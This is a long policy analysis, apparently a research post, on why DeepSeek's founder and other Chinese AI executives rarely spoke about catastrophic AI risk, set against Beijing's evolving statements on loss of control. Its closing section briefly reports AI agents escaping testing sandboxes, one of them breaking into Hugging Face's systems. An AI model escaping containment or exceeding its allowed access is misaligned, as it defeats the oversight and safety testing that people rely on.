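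The infrastructure also relates to the self-improvement Liang had described to investors. DeepSeek uses agents to build the environments in which it trains and tests other agents, because people could not make enough of them by hand. Researchers set the rules and check the quality, so this is far from a model designing its own successor, but AI is already doing some of the work of producing better AI. Thorbecke cites an argument by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab that many in the West underestimate China's progress in this area, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. The paper, for example, presents the practice as a way of producing environments at scale.

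### The Security Council meeting

Four days after DeepSeek submitted that paper, it had a chance to address the UN Security Council. Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week*, relayed a Reuters report that the company would join OpenAI and Anthropic at a meeting on AI and international security. Zhang (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, quoted Chinese experts who thought the invitations reflected Chinese companies' growing role in global discussions of AI.

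Xinhua named four invited speakers at the 23 September meeting: the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. All four told the council that rapid progress in AI brought risks. Bengio went furthest, saying that AI companies themselves admit catastrophic risks, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) also listed executives from the three companies.

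Neither Xinhua nor The News International mentioned a speech by DeepSeek. Someone from the company may have attended without speaking, or the plan may have fallen through. Xinhua would have had good reason to mention a leading Chinese company that addressed the council, so DeepSeek probably did not speak. If it did, its remarks are not on the public record.

DeepSeek's staff continued to talk about speed. On 20 October the company open-sourced DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for large numbers of users. Gao Xi, a research engineer, said the aim was to help AGI arrive sooner, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster*. He described the opponent in the race as "the passing time" rather than other AI companies.

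## Why did DeepSeek say so little about risk?

DeepSeek may have kept quiet about AI's dangers partly because officials told it to, or because Liang was afraid of offending them. Anyone who knows what happened to Jack Ma will suspect as much. But Liang also avoided publicity long before officials took an interest in him, and he may not think the danger is pressing. A company that gives its models away has commercial reasons to leave the subject alone, and DeepSeek was very small when it became famous.

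### Five explanations

The argument for official pressure rests on DeepSeek's importance to Beijing after January 2025. If Liang, its founder, had warned that AI might escape human control, officials could have taken it as doubt about the national project he had come to represent. They would not have needed to order him to keep quiet, because Link and Hassid both found that vague limits make people hold back, and he had much to lose.

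A little direct evidence suggests that people at DeepSeek think about censorship. In his September 2026 post about AI and his work, the engineer Liu Shengyu wrote that AI might lead to communism, then broke off because he worried that the passage "won't clear the censors" (translated in Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). But he added no such aside when he wrote elsewhere in the post that everyone was fixated on destroying themselves and that he had no choice but to join the arms race.

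Liang may also dislike publicity. In July 2024, when few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek, the journalist Lily Yu called the company the most discreet of China's seven large-model startups in her introduction to his second Waves interview. According to Feng, only a couple of photographs of him circulate online. He came from a hedge fund, where people make money from methods that their competitors don't know. Fame would not necessarily make such a person more open, and might make him withdraw further. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he says in the investor transcript that he doesn't want individual researchers glorified and insists that DeepSeek's staff are regular people.

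Or Liang may not be very worried. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, Lily Kuo writes that many people in China see AI doomsday warnings as remote and distinctly Western. She suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by simply pulling the plug, cutting off the internet and rounding up those responsible. A founder who trusts the state to do that would see loss of control as something the police could handle. Liang would have less reason for such trust than most, since a blackout in China would not reach copies of his models abroad. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Many of the worst scenarios involve superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

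Admitting danger would also have hurt DeepSeek's interests. Because DeepSeek releases its weights, any serious danger it acknowledges becomes an argument against its release policy. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief, warn that the Chinese government is not guaranteed to keep supporting open weights. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, cite Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore. Sun said Chinese companies are reluctant to publicise risks because a model with known risks has trouble winning acceptance from regulators and investors at home. She contrasted them with OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish risk reports partly to help with fundraising.

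DeepSeek was already under suspicion abroad. By March 2025, bureaus of the US Commerce Department had banned it from government devices, as had Virginia, Texas, New York and other states, according to Freifeld's *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* (2025). The same article says 21 state attorneys general wanted Congress to legislate. OpenAI urged the US government to ban DeepSeek's models and called the project "state-subsidized", according to ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees*. The US later held off blacklisting the company, according to the headline *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek, more than 100 firms deemed security risks*.

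Chips made publicity even riskier for DeepSeek. In December 2025 The Information reported that the company was developing its next major model on several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars China from having. An executive who agreed to an interview about AI safety would probably have faced questions about those chips too.

The last explanation is that DeepSeek was a small research firm without the staff to produce policy statements. It had about 130 employees in early 2025, fewer than High-Flyer. Kevin Xu, who writes the blog Interconnected, thought it was more like a university than a company. Liang told investors that he kept the company on its main task by turning down other projects, and that in 2025 it had considered closing its consumer products because it put so little work into them. A company that had considered closing its own chatbot seems unlikely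 to have employed people to write about catastrophic risk.

### How officials handled DeepSeek

Reports of official restrictions began less than two weeks after the symposium. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Timsina (2025) covered the story for Reuters in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, and Beijing did not immediately respond to Reuters. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request.

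The advice was to avoid travel to the United States and its allies unless the trip was absolutely necessary. Anyone who went had to report their plans to the authorities beforehand and tell them afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. There was no formal ban, and the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*.

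The Journal also reported that Liang had declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris that February. Timsina's account does not connect Liang's refusal to official advice, and the summit took place a week before the symposium. Another founder had cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on Beijing's instructions, so officials were already controlling some founders' travel before the symposium.

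In March 2025 The Information reported that High-Flyer was holding the passports of key DeepSeek employees, especially those in research and development, so that they could not leave China without approval. NDTV and several other outlets repeated the story, but all of them relied on that one report, which cited three anonymous sources, according to *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports*. The stated purpose of holding the passports was to stop leaks of information that might count as trade secrets or even state secrets.

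ForkLog wrote that High-Flyer had been forced to keep the passports, while The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* left open whether the company or the authorities had imposed the rule. The Information said in the same report that officials in Zhejiang were screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers.

The controls became broader and more formal in 2026. On 26 May, Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that strategically important AI staff at private firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba now needed official approval before going abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that company policy was hard to tell from government guidance in practice. On 1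 June the government published outbound investment rules that restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders, and they took effect a month later (Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*). Unlike the earlier measures, which were reported through anonymous sources, these rules are public.

None of these reports mentions an instruction about what to say on AI risk. The reasons they give for the controls are leaks of sensitive information, American companies acquiring Chinese technology, key employees leaving, and executives being detained abroad. The controls could still have discouraged discussion, because an engineer who has to tell officials whom he met will hesitate to talk to foreign safety researchers about loss of control. But they did not silence companies in general. Alibaba was also subject to the controls, and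 its chairman, Joe Tsai, still promoted its AI plans in Paris three weeks after Bloomberg's report, though he may not have needed permission to travel.

### The state's stake

Liang had refused outside money for years. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), a state fund for the chip industry, was leading DeepSeek's first outside funding round. Fortune described the money as a cheque from the Chinese government.

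The deal turned out differently, closing in June at more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to two people with direct knowledge who spoke to The Information. Jiang (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang was the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money.

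The state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invested 1 billion yuan in DeepSeek, a tenth of what Tencent invested, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts DeepSeek's valuation after the round at about 351 billion yuan, a figure implied by a regulatory filing in July. At that valuation, the fund's investment would buy about 0.3% of DeepSeek (1 ÷ 351).

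The state fund did get unusual terms. Other investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by Liang and could not sell for five years. Only the state fund was exempt, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026), which relayed The Information's account. Earlier reports had named a different state investor, and Sun (2026) still thought it unclear how state money had entered the deal. Liang's team also insisted on verifying investors' identities, according to Sun's source, so by then DeepSeek was doing some screening of its own.

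With a 0.3% stake, the state fund can't outvote Liang, though it may have influence that doesn't depend on votes. Its investment also doesn't explain why DeepSeek had already been quiet for years when the fund invested in 2026.

### Testing the explanations

The table sets out what we would expect to see if each explanation were the main one. The last row gives what actually happened.

| Main explanation | Before February 2025 | Subjects avoided later | Closed investor meeting | Wuzhen, November 2025 | After Beijing spoke of loss of control |
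|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official pressure | More talk of risk than later | Those that officials might dislike | More talk of risk than in public | Attends, keeps to safe subjects | Begins to discuss control |
| Habit of privacy | Little talk | All | More talk in general | Liang stays away | No change |
| Liang not worried | No mention of catastrophe | Catastrophic risk | No mention | A colleague may think differently | No change |
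| Cost of admitting danger | Less caution, with no foreign bans yet | Its models' dangers, and chips | No mention, because investors want returns | Only dangers that don't put users off | No change |
| Small staff | Little talk | All except technical work | No effect | Skips most events | More talk as staff grows |
| What happened | Two interviews, no catastrophe | Nearly all except technical work | No mention | Liang absent; Chen warned about jobs | No public statement by Liang |

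Liang had given only two interviews by February 2025, so neither the symposium nor the travel curbs can have started DeepSeek's silence. Official pressure could still have played some part, since Chinese founders had known Ma's story since 2020.

Liang spoke openly in his two interviews. He talked at length about AGI and said Chinese companies had settled for copying when they should have been innovating. He even named a social danger, the concentration of AI in a few companies. A dislike of publicity explains why he gave only two interviews, but not why he discussed AGI in both without mentioning that AGI itself might be dangerous.

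After R1, DeepSeek was silent about nearly everything. The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits*, a reprint from the South China Morning Post, reported that Liang had made no public comments and given no interviews for a month. The company turned away visitors and potential investors, and would not discuss its team, internal structure or research schedule. Thorbecke (2025) noted in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* that by November it had skipped nearly all the major technology conferences and published no long policy recommendations. DeepSeek was also silent about pay, hiring and its next model, so the absence of warnings about catastrophe fits a reserved founder with few staff better than a founder afraid to discuss one forbidden subject.

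But a habit that predates DeepSeek's fame can't explain everything that happened afterward. The South Korean outlet Digital Today, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that DeepSeek researchers' online activity had fallen sharply by April 2026. Official concern about leaks, or DeepSeek's own, could have caused the drop. So could DeepSeek's concern about rivals such as ByteDance and Tencent, which were competing for AI researchers.

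A lack of staff has become a weaker explanation each year. DeepSeek had 212 people in research and engineering in December 2025 and 270 by April 2026, and two months later it had billions of dollars to hire more. It also published long technical papers and free code throughout, and could have added a page of safety results to the V4 paper without a press office. DeepSeek had reportedly evaluated its models for frontier risks by September 2025. If so, somebody chose not to publish the results. The most natural reason is the harm that admitting danger could do to the company, and Chang and Hsiao cite Sun's argument to explain this decision.

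The explanation that talking about risk would have hurt DeepSeek also has weaknesses. The American complaints about DeepSeek were mostly about data. In a letter to state governors, members of Congress warned that DeepSeek's users were unknowingly handing contracts and financial records to the Chinese Communist Party. A calm statement about loss of control would not have made that charge worse. DeepSeek has also admitted some dangers in print, including that a jailbroken R1 could help someone make explosives. And Liang did not mention catastrophe in his interviews in 2023 and 2024, before any American bans on DeepSeek.

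### What the closed meeting can show

The investor transcript is the best available evidence about Liang's own views. He spoke for hours, mainly about AGI, to people he expected to keep quiet, and the dangers of AGI never came up. If he had been worried but afraid to say so in public, this would have been a good opportunity to say so in private.

His other remarks make the omission more striking. According to ChinaTalk, he told the investors that his competitors needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) describes Chinese media reports that he admitted China relied on Nvidia and persistently lagged behind the United States. Those remarks could have caused him trouble in both Washington and Beijing. Since he was willing to make them, he was not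 weighing every word for political safety, and a sentence about the risks of AGI would have been mild by comparison.

A month before the transcript leaked, a source told Jiang that Liang had said DeepSeek wanted to do anything that would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. The meeting also fits that account, which adds to the evidence that the transcript is broadly genuine. Liang sounds like a founder absorbed in one problem.

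Still, Liang was speaking to investors. He was raising 50 billion yuan, and a founder raising money has good reason not to say that his product might one day be catastrophic. The investors also influenced what he talked about, and they asked most about whether DeepSeek could train its models on Chinese chips. Nobody has published a list of attendees, but the state AI fund invested in the same round, so one of its staff may have been there. The meeting was online, which made it easy to record, and Liang must have known that his remarks could leak. DeepSeek has never confirmed the transcript, so an editor could have cut something.

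We can roughly estimate how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a privately worried founder would have raised the dangers in such a meeting half the time, and an unworried one would have done so one time in twenty. Silence would then be about twice as likely from the unworried founder (0.95 against 0.5). That should noticeably lower our confidence that Liang was worried, but someone who started out fairly sure he was could reasonably still think so.

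### The exception at Wuzhen

DeepSeek's appearance at the government-organised Wuzhen conference in November 2025 was its first in public for almost a year, according to RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025). DeepSeek has not explained why it went. The most likely reason is that refusing would have been awkward. The conference was in its home province, and the panel brought together six well-known Hangzhou firms (listed by DIGITIMES). If DeepSeek had been missing, people would have asked why, much as investors did when they couldn't find Baidu's founder at the symposium. So official pressure may explain DeepSeek's decision to speak at Wuzhen better than it explains the company's usual silence.

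Liang sent Chen Deli in his place, as a founder who dislikes publicity would. Chen's warning about mass unemployment is harder to explain if DeepSeek was under strict instructions. Thorbecke describes the social effects of AI as a topic Beijing had spent years trying to suppress, and a company anxious to please could have sent someone to talk about efficiency instead. Nobody has reported that officials punished Chen or DeepSeek for the warning. The following April, Chen announced V4 on his personal X account, and Digital Today called him the company's new public face.

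The organisers may have seen Chen's remarks in advance, and job losses are a different subject from catastrophic risk. A warning that AI will replace most workers in 10 to 20 years also does little to put customers off a model they can download today, and may even persuade them that the model is powerful. The episode is therefore evidence against a complete gag on DeepSeek, but it gives little indication of whether Chen could also have discussed human extinction.

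### After Beijing spoke of loss of control

If executives kept quiet because they thought the subject was forbidden, official statements on it should have made them more willing to speak. In September 2025, two months before Wuzhen, China's internet regulator revised its AI safety framework to warn that AI might gain "self-awareness", escape human control and seek outside resources to copy itself, according to Chang and Hsiao. In July 2026 Xi himself spoke about the risk of humans losing control of AI.

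State media also covered AI risk. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed excerpts from an interview in which Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a People's Daily commentator why safety should come first. On 10 September, Guangming Online carried a Global Times report about three Anthropic researchers who feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade (Cowhig (2026) translated it in *2026*). Liu published his post three days later, and it drew more than 100,000 views in two days (박, 2026, *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격*). Yicai Global reported his predictions about programming.

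So there was no general ban on the subject in 2026, yet Liang still made no public statement, which counts against fear as the main explanation. DeepSeek's September paper on badly behaved agents carried his name, but engineers have their own reasons to write about such problems. Other laboratories talked more about self-improving AI, though mainly as a goal. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.

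The test is weaker than it looks because the official line had two sides. Xi said in September 2026 that AI must be kept under human control. In the same month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown, and the Chinese foreign ministry called the proposal "fearmongering" while state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). A careful founder could conclude that he could safely repeat Xi's words but not suggest anything that might slow Chinese companies down. He could also decide that there was little point in speaking just to repeat Xi.

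Zeng is a scientist, and Beijing may tolerate more from him than from the head of a national champion. Liu's case is also ambiguous. The day after his post, he published another saying that the first expressed only his personal view and was not meant to be about how unlikeable Anthropic was. Someone at DeepSeek or in government may have asked him to clarify this, or he may have been tired of readers who cared only about his remarks on Anthropic.

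### Which explanations survive

DeepSeek's small staff can explain some of its silence about risk in early 2025, but not the lack of published safety results in 2026. An explicit order not to discuss catastrophic risk is possible, but nobody has reported one, and DeepSeek's behaviour can be explained without it.

Liang's dislike of publicity best explains how little he said overall, because it predated his fame and covered almost every subject. It can't explain why he left out catastrophe on the three long occasions when he did talk about AGI. He may not have been very worried, or admitting danger may have hurt him or the company. The early interviews suggest he wasn't very worried, since he had less to lose then by admitting danger. The unpublished risk evaluation suggests that the company, at least, kept quiet for fear of the consequences, because someone there took the dangers seriously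 enough to test for them. Both reasons probably contributed by 2026, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

Fear of offending officials is the hardest explanation to separate from the others, because a frightened founder and a private one would both decline interviews, skip conferences and send a colleague to Wuzhen. The candour of the investor meeting suggests that fear was not the main reason Liang avoided this subject, but fear could easily have strengthened a preference he already had. Internal messages or notes from DeepSeek's discussions of the risk evaluation could clarify the reasons more than another public speech would. A share listing might also help, because DeepSeek would have to describe the risks facing the business in its prospectus. The company was preparing for a listing in mid-2026, before the leak reportedly led Liang to postpone it.

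## Did later official warnings about AI do more than the symposium?

The symposium was about business, and executives may have been waiting for a signal on AI itself. If so, they would talk about AI's dangers when leaders did, and a warmer policy towards private firms would make little difference. This explanation can be tested against later official statements. Between April 2025 and November 2026, officials went from asking for "controllable" AI to publishing a warning in the Party's theory journal that AI could threaten human survival.

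Liang made no public statement about catastrophic risk even after Xi himself raised loss of control in July 2026, but leaders of other companies may have responded differently.

### The official record

Officials had already described the risk of AI escaping human control when Xi met the entrepreneurs in February 2025. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the idea to an AI safety framework released in September 2024 under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

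| Date | Source | On human control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | First AI safety framework | AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control |
| 17 February 2025 | Xi at the symposium | Nothing on AI |
| 25 April 2025 | Xi at a Politburo study session | AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" |
| September 2025 | Second framework | AI's intelligence might leap suddenly; adds a principle of "preventing loss of control" |
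| January 2026 | Xi at a Politburo study session | Loss of control, in a discussion of future technologies in general |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | "Operational loss of control" is a security risk, and users should have the final say |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | First known mention by Xi of loss of control as a danger of AI in particular |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | AI shows a "self-accelerating trend" that might exceed human control |
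| 16 November 2026 | The Party journal Qiushi | In an "intelligence explosion", AI could threaten human survival |

A founder at the symposium could therefore have cited an official document on AI competing with humans for control. Yet in the nine known remarks they made over the next 17 months, executives of the invited firms other than DeepSeek never gave such a warning. The second framework did not prompt one either, although an expert commentary on the regulator's website described the framework's new principle as a guard against threats to human survival. If official warnings do make executives freer to speak, a regulator's technical document is apparently not enough.

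Xi's own early remarks were vaguer. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Party's group of about two dozen top leaders, that AI brought new risks as well as great opportunities, and asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency plans. In July Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference, a yearly event in Shanghai, that society urgently needed more agreement on how to balance development and security, according to SpaceDaily. An executive could agree with all of this without mentioning a catastrophe.

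### What Xi said in Shanghai

Xi gave the keynote at the same conference on 17 July 2026, his first appearance there in person. Early in the speech he asked how people should get along with thinking machines. Risk was the second of his four main points, after openness and innovation. According to the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he called for attention to AI's "inherent and secondary risks" and wanted laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control".

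Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies found an explicit reference to "loss of control" (*shikong*) in the Chinese text, though the phrase does not appear in the English passage on risk. She was one of five specialists who commented on the conference in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project, and they disagreed about how much the speech meant.

Arcesati thought the words "inherent risks" might show that Xi was worried about flaws in the design of models. But Chinese officials also use "control" to mean political control, cybersecurity or reliance on domestic technology. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's top theory journal said that human control included preserving people's judgment and power. Arcesati therefore doubted that China's leaders were worried about alignment as safety researchers abroad use the term.

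Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful" change. Leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in a list, but Xi gave it a prominent place and had done much the same at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu attributed this to Chinese models approaching the frontier, which meant Beijing needed to engage with other countries' concerns if it wanted to lead. Lu left open whether the change was opportunistic.

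Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish, though Xi still backed open-source AI. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, thought the conference was meant to win friends in developing countries. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended, wrote that companies would interpret the officials' careful language and might benefit from aligning with it.

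Sacks's observation is close to the account we are testing, but companies could have drawn several lessons. If Lu is right, a founder who talked about loss of control would have been agreeing with the leadership. But a founder who expected Schaefer's stricter rules had a new reason to stay quiet, because admitting a danger might bring inspections sooner. In the same speech, Xi also praised open source and compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability", which hardly sounds like a request for companies to slow down.

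### From the regulator to the Party journal

The next statements were more alarming. On 13 September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in a government outlet that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a translation and commentary in the French journal Le Grand Continent, notes that Chen borrowed phrases from Xi's Shanghai speech, and argues that the Party worries most about its hold on politics. Reuters highlighted Chen's warning about foreign models, which a Chinese executive could have repeated safely.

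Framework 3.0 came out the same month and, according to Thorbecke, called for vigilance about whether AI's self-acceleration could exceed human control. It also appeared in English, apparently for Western readers.

The journal Qiushi went further in an article on 16 November. According to jacquesthibs, the article was about an "intelligence explosion", a process in which AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations. Matt Sheehan, a China analyst, called it the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet that authoritative. But some readers may take the article as the journal's own view, and the Chinese term *zhineng baofa* can also mean a looser "intelligence burst". The article also did not call for slower development.

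Three days later, in an essay for Guangming Daily, a Party newspaper, two scholars from Huzhou Normal University quoted Xi's Shanghai questions and urged readers to guard against the risk of AI losing control. They spent most of the essay on helping poorer countries get computing power and training. By then, an academic could mention loss of control in passing, in a sentence about the digital divide. A founder who mentioned it the same way would have attracted little notice and said little about the risk.

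### What company leaders said

The best-known executive to respond was Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen. On 17 September, at the company's annual conference in Shanghai, a journalist asked what Huawei thought of recent American calls to slow AI development. According to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), Xu replied that American companies had so much computing power that perhaps only they knew how advanced their models were, and that they might perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers could not. He concluded that the Chinese "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too.

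Xu also wanted a balance between developing AI and managing its risks, which was close to Premier Li's formula from the year before. Huawei itself published the exchange on 5 October, so it evidently thought his answer was safe to circulate. According to IT Home, a Chinese technology site, Xu added in the published version that people should at least make sure AI does good and not evil.

His premise has some support. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Oxford researcher Zilan Qian, who told the Wall Street Journal that people in American labs might see more dangerous things because progress there was faster. But his conclusion does not follow. Chinese developers could study what the Americans reported, or test their own models more thoroughly, without first building something more dangerous. Huawei is also China's main domestic supplier of the equipment for training advanced models,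 so faster development would bring it more customers, although Xu said it already could not meet demand.

Xu made another remark that day that was in some ways bolder. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, he said all entrepreneurs hoped that China and the United States could live in peace and that neither government would interfere in markets. The remark was polite, blamed Washington equally, and was much milder than Ma's attack on regulators in 2020. Still, Xu's remarks that afternoon suggest that a Huawei chairman was at least as comfortable asking governments to leave business alone as describing what AI might do to people.

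Others talked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. Alibaba's Eddie Wu had called this self-iteration. Jacquesthibs reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist called it "a very plain idea". ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that a growing number of Chinese scientists see it as a promising route to AGI, though they generally don't expect a rapid explosion driven by software alone. If they expect it to be gradual, they have less reason to fear it.

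Levi Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, reported on 2 November that Tang Jie of Zhipu considered self-improvement a critical path to AGI that could transform research but would also create new risks for human oversight. In January Tang had discussed superintelligence only as a goal. This is the clearest case of the head of a Chinese model company raising the question of control after Xi's speech, although Tang still wanted to build self-improving AI.

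Zhang Hongjiang was blunter. He used to run the software company Kingsoft, founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and now works for the venture capital firm Source Code Capital. In Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, an interview from a forum in Singapore, he said developers should put more effort into testing models than into making them more capable. He did not trust countries or companies to restrain themselves, so he wanted cross-border supervision. "National interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival," he said. He thought AI would be harder to supervise than nuclear weapons, because satellites and seismic monitors can detect a nuclear test, while AI models are software and many companies are building them.

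| Speaker | Was the firm at the symposium? | Date in 2026 | Position | Raised human control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Xu, Huawei | Yes (Ren Zhengfei) | 17 September | Speed up until Chinese developers can feel the risks | Only indirectly |
| Zhang Hongjiang, Source Code Capital | No | Published 29 September | Put testing ahead of capability, with supervision across borders | Yes |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | No | Reported 2 November | Pursue self-improvement, which brings risks for oversight | Yes |
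| Tencent's chief AI scientist | Yes (Pony Ma) | By 21 November | Self-improvement is a plain idea | No |

The two people who raised human control came from firms Xi had not invited, and the two from invited firms treated faster or self-improving AI as normal. Four people are too few to prove a pattern, but the table does not support the idea that the symposium made its guests more outspoken on this subject than their competitors.

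The timing of executives' remarks gives only weak support to the idea that later official warnings did more than the symposium. Between the symposium and mid-July 2026, leaders of Chinese technology companies other than DeepSeek made twelve known remarks about AI, none about catastrophic risk. They made three more afterwards, not counting those by Zhang, who is an investor, and one of the three, Tang's, is about control. If the timing made no difference, a single remark of that kind among the fifteen would have a one in five chance (3 ÷ 15) of being in the last three.

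Tang's company had also signed the Seoul commitments before any of the official statements in the first table, so its leaders may be more willing than others to discuss safety, whatever Xi says.

### Nobody wanted to slow down

Dario Amodei published his proposal for a slowdown in an essay on 12 September. Elon Musk agreed with him within hours, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would take similar steps. No head of a Chinese AI company is known to have joined them by early December, and Xu recommended the opposite when asked directly.

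Zhang came closest to supporting a slowdown. He said a "zero-sum" attitude, which treats one country's pause only as a chance for another to catch up, was inappropriate for AI. Moving effort from capability to testing would probably slow capability development. But in the interview he did not call for a pause or endorse Amodei's plan, and he was speaking as an investor who had no model of his own to delay.

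State media had made it awkward to endorse the American calls for a slowdown. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published by Global Times on the evening after Xu spoke, concluded that the Americans had an "ulterior motive" of keeping their lead in the market. It pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion in a share listing, and that the company had bought enormous amounts of computing power. One of its experts, Liu Dian of Fudan University, argued that established companies could afford more testing and audits, while later entrants would struggle.

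Some of this is persuasive. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, made the same complaint, and a company that truly wanted to slow down could start by slowing its own work. But a rule that benefits the company proposing it can still be needed, and the newspaper's evidence about share listings has no bearing on whether advanced AI might escape control.

The newspaper's reporters accepted that legitimate safety concerns required global discussion. Four days earlier, Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), in the same paper, had argued that even the winner of an AI race could not escape AI's risks. The foreign ministry's much-quoted complaint about "fear-mongering" was also narrower than it sounds, because the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger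 American national security.

In the same essay, Amodei supported continued controls on selling advanced chips to China and said that democratic countries had to stay ahead. A Chinese founder who endorsed the essay would have been endorsing restrictions on his own company. The leaders of companies such as Huawei and DeepSeek therefore had a reason to stay silent even without an instruction from Beijing.

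They could have drafted a version without the chip controls, but apparently nobody did. The day after Amodei's essay, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh published a comparison of statements on AI risk by leading American figures with four entries from China. He found that nearly all the Americans from AI labs named loss of control, and that Chinese leaders were not writing essays of that kind. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further and told the All-In Summit that nobody in China talks about AI doom, according to IT Home. A slowdown would hurt Huang's chip sales, and Zhang's interview shows that he was wrong about "nobody", but he was nearly right about the heads of the large companies.

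### What else changed that summer

Xu, Zhang and Tang all spoke after Amodei's essay, which appeared eight weeks after Xi's speech. If Xi's words alone had given executives the confidence to speak, we might expect at least one of them to have spoken in those eight weeks. Xu talked about risk because a journalist asked him about the Americans. Neither he nor Zhang mentions Xi in the reports of their remarks.

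Zhang's own stated reason was an incident in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. He was alarmed that the model had done this without being designed to do harm, and that it could plan such behaviour without realizing the risks. In August, according to The Straits Times, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past the limits of a testing sandbox built by Britain's AI Security Institute. Thorbecke credits the finding to an American company, Frontier Security. Either way, the episode weakens Xu's suggestion that Chinese models were not yet advanced enough to run into this type of problem.

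The July break-in was also good publicity for Zhipu. Hugging Face used the company's open GLM-5.2 model to analyse the attack because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful. So a Chinese founder could look helpful while discussing a serious AI incident that summer.

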